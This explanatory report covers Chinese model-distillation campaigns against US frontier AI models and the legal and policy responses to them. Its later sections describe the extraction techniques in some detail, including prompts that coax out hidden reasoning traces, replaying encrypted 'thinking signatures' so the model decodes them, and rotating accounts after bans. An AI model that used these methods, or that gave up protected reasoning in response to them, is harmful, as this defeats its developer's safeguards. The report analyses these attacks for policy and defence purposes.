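# How the US government and AI companies coordinate against Chinese extraction of frontier AI technology

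## How can a model's abilities be copied from its answers?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to theirs over the internet. Chinese developers compete with them while US export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. A developer can learn from a model it does not own by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation. The model that gives the answers is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Since early 2026, the US government and the American companies have moved towards shared action against this use of distillation.

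Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which breaks the terms of use of the model being copied. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review carried by AsiaOne, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. Officials and companies often call unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation", an "attack" or "theft". The word "theft" is contested because distillation itself is not illegal and breaking terms of use is primarily a contract matter.

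### Insiders, intruders and customers

AI know-how can leave a company through insiders, intruders or its models' answers, which it sells to customers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave examples of the first two in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

An insider can steal documents or code. In January 2026, US prosecutors won their first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act, against Linwei Ding, who had taken large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge of their old company's private techniques for designing and training models, some of which can be stated in a single sentence.

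A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are the most valuable thing an intruder can steal. A leading model's weights probably fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone with that file can run and modify the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. In the break-ins Toner described, the attackers took other things. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and extracted details of the company's methods, and in spring 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers.

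A distiller needs only the access that any customer has, usually through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives answers. This requires no accomplice or break-in. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the distiller doesn't take them. Distillation yields less than stealing the weights would, because answers are only samples of what a model does. As Toner told the senators, nobody can take a whole model that way.

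### The original method, and what an API leaves of it

Distillation got its name at Google, in Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A very large model, or several models averaged together, gave the best predictions but needed too much computing power to serve to many users. The three researchers wanted a small model that could predict as well as the large one.

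Hinton and colleagues trained the small model to match the probabilities that the large model gave to every possible label, including the wrong ones. They called these probabilities soft targets. For a photograph of a BMW, the large model may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The ratio between the two contains information about which things resemble each other, which an ordinary training label ("BMW" and nothing else) leaves out.

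Since the small probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, the method first flattens the list. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each label i and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1, the probabilities are about 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 per cent. At T = 5, they are about 70, 21 and 9 per cent, and the garbage truck's probability is now large enough for the student to learn that cars resemble trucks. The student trains at the same raised temperature to minimise −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability and qᵢ is the student's. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

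On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors, and a larger one made 67. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities the larger one assigned to each digit, known as soft targets. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities the larger network gave them on pictures of other digits.

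A language model is a classifier too. At each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the 2015 method would need all of those probabilities. An API normally returns only the text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that APIs do not expose what the original method requires, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for today's practice. In the formula, the student's target is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the rest, so the quantity to minimise becomes −log q for that one token. The student learns less from each answer than it would from the full probabilities, so a distiller has to collect many answers and select them carefully.

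### From prompts to a trained student

Distillation can target particular skills, so a developer first chooses problems that use the skills it wants to copy, such as programming or mathematics. Software then sends these prompts to the model and stores each one with its answer. Each pair is called an exchange. Companies report the size of distillation campaigns by the number of exchanges, which has reached millions in some cases.

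The developer then removes duplicates and garbled answers. Where a problem has a checkable solution, a program can also discard every wrong answer. This filtering matters because the remaining answers are better than the teacher's average output. Finally, the developer fine-tunes an existing model, which means continuing its training on the remaining question-and-answer pairs and adjusting its weights so that the teacher's text becomes more probable.

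These methods do not always work. According to Interconnects, researchers have seen many cases in which a given teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. It called this sort of distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

A teacher model can also help without supplying any text for the student to imitate. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes no intelligence, but judging whether a model has moved a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable grader, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS. A frontier model can do this grading, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)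 described requests that used its Claude models to mark answers against a rubric.

Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that are varied and hard enough for the student to learn from. A strong model can write tens of thousands of them. It can also clean existing training data, a use that Interconnects considered common and rather benign. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that the word "distillation" now covers using a model as a judge or verifier as well as training on its answers. A count of exchanges can therefore mix different activities and gives only a crude idea of what a student gained.

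### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Recent models write out step-by-step working before they answer. Distillers most want this working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. A student trained only on the answer to a competition problem, such as "204", learns almost nothing about how to solve the next one. A trace shows how the teacher split up the problem, where it identified a mistake and what it tried instead, all of which the student can learn to imitate. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* observed that reasoning is also among the most expensive abilities to develop. Copying it therefore saves a lot of money.

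For this reason most developers hide the full trace and show at most a summary. Distillers have tried to get round this, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which several US developers share security information. Some prompts are designed to extract the trace itself. Others ask the model to criticise a piece of reasoning or to explain in full how it would grade one. Anthropic also saw requests for the reasoning behind an answer already given. The model's reply to such a request is a reconstruction that may not match the reasoning that produced the answer, but it may still be good training material.

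### The Shanghai experiments

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, tested how far such reconstructions go. The team, centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wanted to match o1, the reasoning model family that OpenAI had announced in September 2024. They had earlier tried to produce long reasoning by searching through many possible solution paths, which is slow and expensive. This time they used the smaller o1-mini, which showed only a summary of its reasoning, and prompted it to fill the summary out, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024). With OpenAI's terms in mind, the team noted that they did this for research purposes only.

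The paper reports two experiments. For the first, the team gathered olympiad-level problems and kept those with a numerical answer. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the existing solutions at greater length, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on these to get it used to writing long solutions. Then they trained it on the o1 solutions. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the trained Qwen model solved 13, o1-preview 12 and o1-mini 21. The team presented this as surpassing o1-preview, but a lead of one problem in 30 is hardly evidence of that, and the Qwen model stayed far behind o1-mini, whose solutions it had been trained on. The paper gives no score for the Qwen model before distillation, so the result cannot show how much o1-mini's solutions improved it.

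The second experiment, the one in the Reuters review, compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The team selected about 5,000 of the distilled answers, all mathematical, favouring those in which the model reflected on its own work. GPT-4o mini translated them into Chinese, which gave 10,750 examples in the two languages. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on these examples.

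| Test (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, Auto-J set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| General questions, LIMA set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Safety, average of three sets | 94.3 | 93.0 |
| Short factual questions, English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions, Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Resistance to false premises | 89.7 | 92.7 |

The student became better at planning and structuring an answer, and somewhat better at noticing a false assumption in a question, but it did not gain knowledge. Its longer reasoning also led to new kinds of errors. It sometimes wrote as if it were using a search engine and made up the results. Safety fell only slightly overall, but on one of the three sets the score dropped from 92 to 86.5. The evidence for the gains on general questions is three experts' scores for 100 queries. The team trained no comparison model on long solutions from another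 source, so part of the improvement may come from practice at long answers, whatever their source.

In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) notably improved a base model's reasoning with fewer than 920 examples. The distilled model beat versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also used logical connectives more often and tried more than one approach to a problem. A set that small can hold very little mathematics, so the base model presumably already had most of what it needed, and the examples taught it to use that.

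### What distillation cannot supply

Developers build a base model by pre-training it to predict text across much of the public internet and other enormous datasets. A teacher's answers can add to that material, but a few million exchanges do not replace it. The Shanghai team could skip pre-training because Alibaba had already done it and published the weights.

Distillation saves the student's developer some computing power, because the teacher's owner runs the hardware that produces the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. But the developer must still pay to train the student, and the Frontier Model Forum lists available computing power and the number of outputs collected among the factors that determine how capable the student becomes. Reinforcement learning adds to the computing power needed,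 because the student has to learn from its own attempts. A teacher can't generate those attempts for it, and generating them takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether a student model can surpass its teacher. Huang and colleagues held that the teacher's abilities set a ceiling. Lambert gave a counterexample in Interconnects. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. The ceiling seems real for plain imitation. A developer who filters out the teacher's mistakes and then adds reinforcement learning can in principle exceed it, but the extra ability then comes from that developer's own work and chips. In the April 2026 memorandum that accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation, the White House conceded that the resulting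 models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and OpenAI blocks direct access to its API from there. Many users reach the models anyway through what Chinese developers call transfer stations (中转站), grey-market resellers that pass a customer's requests to an American model and send back the answers. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found prices as low as a tenth of the official rate, and customers who were professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary software developers. Anthropic says some of the traffic comes from AI laboratories. But SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that the presence of a transfer station does not prove that every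 customer is distilling.

A distiller that buys access through a reseller may not get the model it paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services used for experiments in 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a check of whether the advertised model was answering. On a medical test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Three services are too few to characterise the whole market, but a student model trained on answers like those would be learning from a much weaker teacher.

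The resellers may also be a source of training data. Every request and answer passes through the reseller's server, and logs from programmers contain long reasoning and solutions that a person has checked. Chinese developers say some resellers collect these logs. Qian could not verify that resellers do this systematically or find out who buys the logs, though collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate openly online.

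## How did the United States respond to AI technology theft before 2026?

Until 2026, a company whose AI technology was taken usually noticed the loss itself, closed the accounts involved and, in a serious case, went to the FBI. Prosecutors then tried to punish whoever had taken the material. The best-documented example is the prosecution of Linwei Ding for taking material from Google.

### The Ding case

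Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid detection for a year.

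The former Google engineer took designs for the hardware and software used to train AI models, but not a model or its weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files included specifications for two generations of Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that divides work among thousands of chips. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised the number to more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gave the government's final figure as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

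While he was copying, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November he sent colleagues a company document that mentioned their experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

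Google discovered the theft in stages. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. On 26 December he resigned, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Three days later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November. It locked his laptop, searched its network records and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Security cameras had also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China, as Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* recounted. The FBI made its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight and 19 months after the first upload.

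Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one of each for every category of secret. Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The espionage offence carries the longer sentence and also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Hickey and Hart (2020) told Congress in *Intellectual Property Violations and China* that American complaints about intellectual property have long covered private Chinese companies as well as the Chinese state. The case, however, depended on the distinction between a company in China and the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

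A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but the espionage convictions were overturned less than seven months later. Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding hoped to work with state-controlled bodies, including his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, dated from the autumn of 2023. Judge Vince Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October, Courthouse News reported. The prosecutors replied that Ding had downloaded the same files to his own computer in December 2023, after the evidence of intent, but they had never argued at trial that the download was itself a theft.

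On 20 August 2026 Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

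The convictions establish that Ding stole the designs, but it is much less clear whether China gained anything from them. In closing arguments, his lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone.

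### Why prosecution comes late and seldom reaches China

Prosecutors generally need enough evidence to convince a jury that someone committed or attempted a crime. In Ding's case, the verdict came more than two years after Google discovered the theft. A sentence may deter other engineers, but anyone who has already learned a stolen chip design still knows it. AI companies replace their models within months, so a stolen method may be obsolete before a court rules on it.

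Prosecutors also have to bring the defendant to court. The FBI could arrest Ding because he was still in the United States. If he had caught his flight, prosecutors probably could not have tried him, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who sought jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation, went to prison only because he travelled to Belgium in 2018 and was arrested there. Prosecutors occasionally succeed against Chinese companies. In 2018 a Wisconsin jury convicted the wind-turbine maker Sinovel of stealing an American supplier's software, seven years after the theft.

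Congress tried to deal with this problem through the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which authorises sanctions on foreigners who take part in significant trade-secret theft. IIPLA's *U.S. Government Implements First Economic Sanctions Targeting Foreign Trade Secret Theft* explained that people who knowingly benefit from such theft are also liable, even if they are outside the jurisdiction of American courts. The government first used the law three years later, in February 2026, against a Russian, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

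The Ding case led the United States to use the law against China on 19 October 2026. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the targets as Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. A MiraclePlus affiliate had agreed to take seven per cent of Zhisuan. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The State Department did not need to show the link to the Chinese government that prosecutors had failed to prove. The sanctions still came nearly three years after Google locked Ding's laptop.

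### Why the law fits distillation badly

Unlike Ding, who copied documents that Google kept from the public, a distiller collects answers that the model's owner sells. The laws that might apply to distillation were written for other conduct.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A model's weights easily qualify, but its ordinary answers do not, because the company sends them to anyone who pays. The federal statute also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, and a distiller can argue that it did only that. The company has a better case if the distiller used a false identity, since the statute treats misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret. It could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals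 court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A judge would still have to accept that a model's abilities are a secret in the way a database is. Hidden reasoning traces are a stronger candidate for protection, because companies deliberately withhold them.

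The main computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A paying API customer has authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose. By the same reasoning, training a rival on answers that a customer could properly obtain is not hacking. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken the law after it received a written demand to stop and then switched internet addresses to get round a block. A distiller that returns under new names after a ban looks much closer to *Power Ventures* than to *Van Buren*. To use that precedent, though, the model's owner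 has to show that the new accounts belong to the party it banned.

Copyright offers even less protection against distillation. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author, so text that a model writes by itself has no copyright for a distiller to infringe. Copyright also does not protect methods or ideas, including the method of reasoning that a distiller wants to copy. OpenAI faces another difficulty because its terms assign any rights it has in an answer to the customer who requested it.

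The remaining legal option was to sue for breach of contract. A distiller that accepts OpenAI's terms and then trains a rival model on the answers is plainly in breach, but damages are hard to win. The company must identify who was behind the accounts, estimate the harm in dollars, and collect from a business whose assets may all be in China. A developer that gets the answers from a transfer station or a public dataset may never have agreed to any terms. The claim can fail even against a known American defendant. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge dismissed contract claims over the copying of public posts from the social network X, partly because they conflicted with federal copyright law. In practice, the remedy was to close the account, which a company could do without going to court. Congress had passed no law on distillation by the end of 2025, and the Model Theft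 Act, a House bill that addresses it, dates from 2026.

### Early prevention concentrated on weights

Some officials and researchers were already trying to prevent AI theft, but they focused mostly on model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. They defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Their advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access. They doubted that companies could reach the highest level without help from national-security agencies, which was an early argument for companies and the government to work together.

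President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024, made foreign operations against American AI developers a higher priority for the intelligence agencies and directed the government to give companies timely warnings about such threats. It did not set up a routine for companies to warn one another. The memorandum also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would greatly lower the cost of recreating a model's abilities. A few million well-chosen exchanges with a model might fit that description, but the memorandum's examples were weights and, in some cases, training data and code.

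In January 2025 the Commerce Department went further and placed model weights under export control for the first time, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mainly about chips. Exporters would have needed a licence to send weights to most countries if the model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. A customer in Shanghai could still have sent prompts to a server in Virginia without a licence, because no weights would have crossed the border. The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would hold back American innovation and damage relations with other countries.

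### DeepSeek's R1 turns attention to answers

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many chips. American officials and companies asked how much of R1 came from OpenAI.

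Bloomberg reported in late January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. Microsoft told OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. They were already unusually close partners, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran much of its computing. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation. It did not publish that evidence, so outsiders could not judge how much data DeepSeek had collected or whether any of it had been used to train R1.

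The White House first responded publicly on 28 January, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News in an interview that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Sacks announced no government measures, but he expected the leading companies to take steps against distillation over the following months and thought this would slow down imitators.

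In April 2025, the House committee on competition with China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report that called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Much of its case rested on a statement from OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's phrasing and way of structuring an argument resembled those of OpenAI's models. The resemblance is suggestive but not proof, because text written by ChatGPT was by then widespread online and any developer could have picked it up there. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI but accepted that its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. It was also unclear whether such distillation was unlawful, as the committee had called it. The report put Congress's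 authority behind a company's findings, but only after R1 was already on the market, and its recommendations focused on export controls and preparing for Chinese advances.

Until September 2025, a Chinese group could buy access to Claude through a subsidiary abroad, even though Anthropic refused to sell it in China. On 5 September, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not sell, wherever the organisation itself operated. Anthropic cited distillation and the Chinese state's power over Chinese companies among its reasons. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The government had not ordered the change. The administration's AI Action Plan had proposed a centre for sharing AI security warnings in July,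 but Anthropic acted alone, and its ban covered only its own products. A subsidiary that lost access to Claude could apply to another American company, or conceal its owners and try Anthropic again.

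## What have AI companies reported about Chinese campaigns?

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attempts to distil their models, and in September Anthropic published much larger figures. The case for coordination rests largely on these disclosures, which the companies based on their own records of who used their models and how.

### The February disclosures

On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House committee on competition with China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo's *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026). OpenAI had made similar complaints about DeepSeek's R1 model a year earlier, but it said DeepSeek's methods had since changed. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were now reaching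 the models through third-party routers that hid the source of their requests, and that employees had written code to collect the answers automatically. OpenAI published the memo while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Some of the prompts told the model to write its reasoning in the user's language, and Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. The policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood told the House China committee in April that Google, like Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, had accused Chinese companies of such attacks. But Google's summary (2026) attributed the extraction attempts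 to "private sector entities all over the world", so its disclosure is weak evidence about China in particular.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, just under 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the company that most worried Washington.

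DeepSeek could have benefited substantially even from its small share of the exchanges. It had about 30 times as many exchanges as the number of answers the Shanghai team used to improve its student model. DeepSeek also asked for unusually valuable material. Besides the reasoning and grading requests described earlier, Anthropic saw it ask for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer users away from censored subjects.

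Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's skill as an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Moonshot's prompts covered programming, data analysis, image recognition and operating a computer through its screen. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on programming and coordinating several tools.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

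A single distillation prompt can look like ordinary work. In one example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Such a pattern can reveal a campaign but not who is running it.

Anthropic attributed campaigns to companies by comparing IP addresses and request metadata and by looking for accounts that shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic said it traced the metadata to specific researchers at the company. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies, which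 Anthropic did not name, had seen the same actors on their own systems.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax had automated its collection and could easily switch it to a new model. The switch does not prove distillation, because ordinary customers also move quickly to new models.

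### Anthropic's larger count in September

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, described by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

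Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

| Company | February post | September report | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
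| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | – | – |

Every request from Alibaba included a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning between text markers before answering. Anthropic said Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

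Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. It said Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, while DeepSeek picked out customers who were using certain programming tools. These requests would give a distiller real problems that people need solved, which invented prompts would not.

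Passing on those customers' requests would also expose their data to an American company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests that DeepSeek passed on contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about this, and it thought DeepSeek's customers probably did not know.

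Moonshot and DeepSeek also got around Anthropic's protection of reasoning traces. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the full trace, called a thinking signature, so that Claude can resume its earlier reasoning when the conversation continues. The two companies saved these signatures and got Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning in new conversations.

The other companies used different methods. Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations with its own models through Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave those customers Claude's answers. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to clean reasoning it had already captured and to grade answers from another American company's model. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. Anthropic said MiniMax set up its own transfer station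 through a shell company, which sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own.

### Why 16 million and 200 million do not form a trend

The September total is about 12 times the February total. This would show a twelvefold growth in distillation only if both totals covered the same length of time, used the same definition of what counts and reflected the same ability to detect it.

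Anthropic's counts can't be compared directly because the periods they cover differ or are unknown. Its February post gave no start or end dates for the three campaigns, so nobody can calculate a daily rate from it. The September counts cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months. Moonshot's September count is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic's DeepSeek count covers only two weeks, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek kept up that pace for longer.

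Anthropic probably also changed what it counted. The September report covers answers passed to customers, of which Moonshot saved "at least a portion" for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already extracted, so counting them as new extraction would count some material twice. The September report gives no figure for MiniMax, which produced most of the February total.

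Anthropic also strengthened its automated detectors during 2026 and began attributing networks of accounts to organisations instead of banning the accounts one at a time. Any increase in the number of campaigns it found may therefore reflect growth in the campaigns or the detection of traffic it had previously missed.

The two Alibaba figures overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic used the same method for both, no more than 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place before 6 June. At least 122 million would then have taken place over the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day during the period covered by the letter. Traffic may have risen that much, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or Anthropic may have later recognised more of the spring traffic as Alibaba's.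 Anthropic has not said which explanation is correct.

Some growth still seems likely. At its peak rate, Alibaba alone would have matched the whole February total in less than six days, and DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was 80 times its February count. These figures show that collection was very large by the summer of 2026, but they don't establish how fast it grew.

### OpenAI's accusation against people linked to Moonshot

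On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It first noticed the activity in early July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

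The method closely resembled the one Anthropic had described earlier that month. Users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that nobody had broken the encryption or got into its databases. The 4,000 users sent an average of four matching prompts each over the two days, so a limit on requests per account would be nearly useless for catching them.

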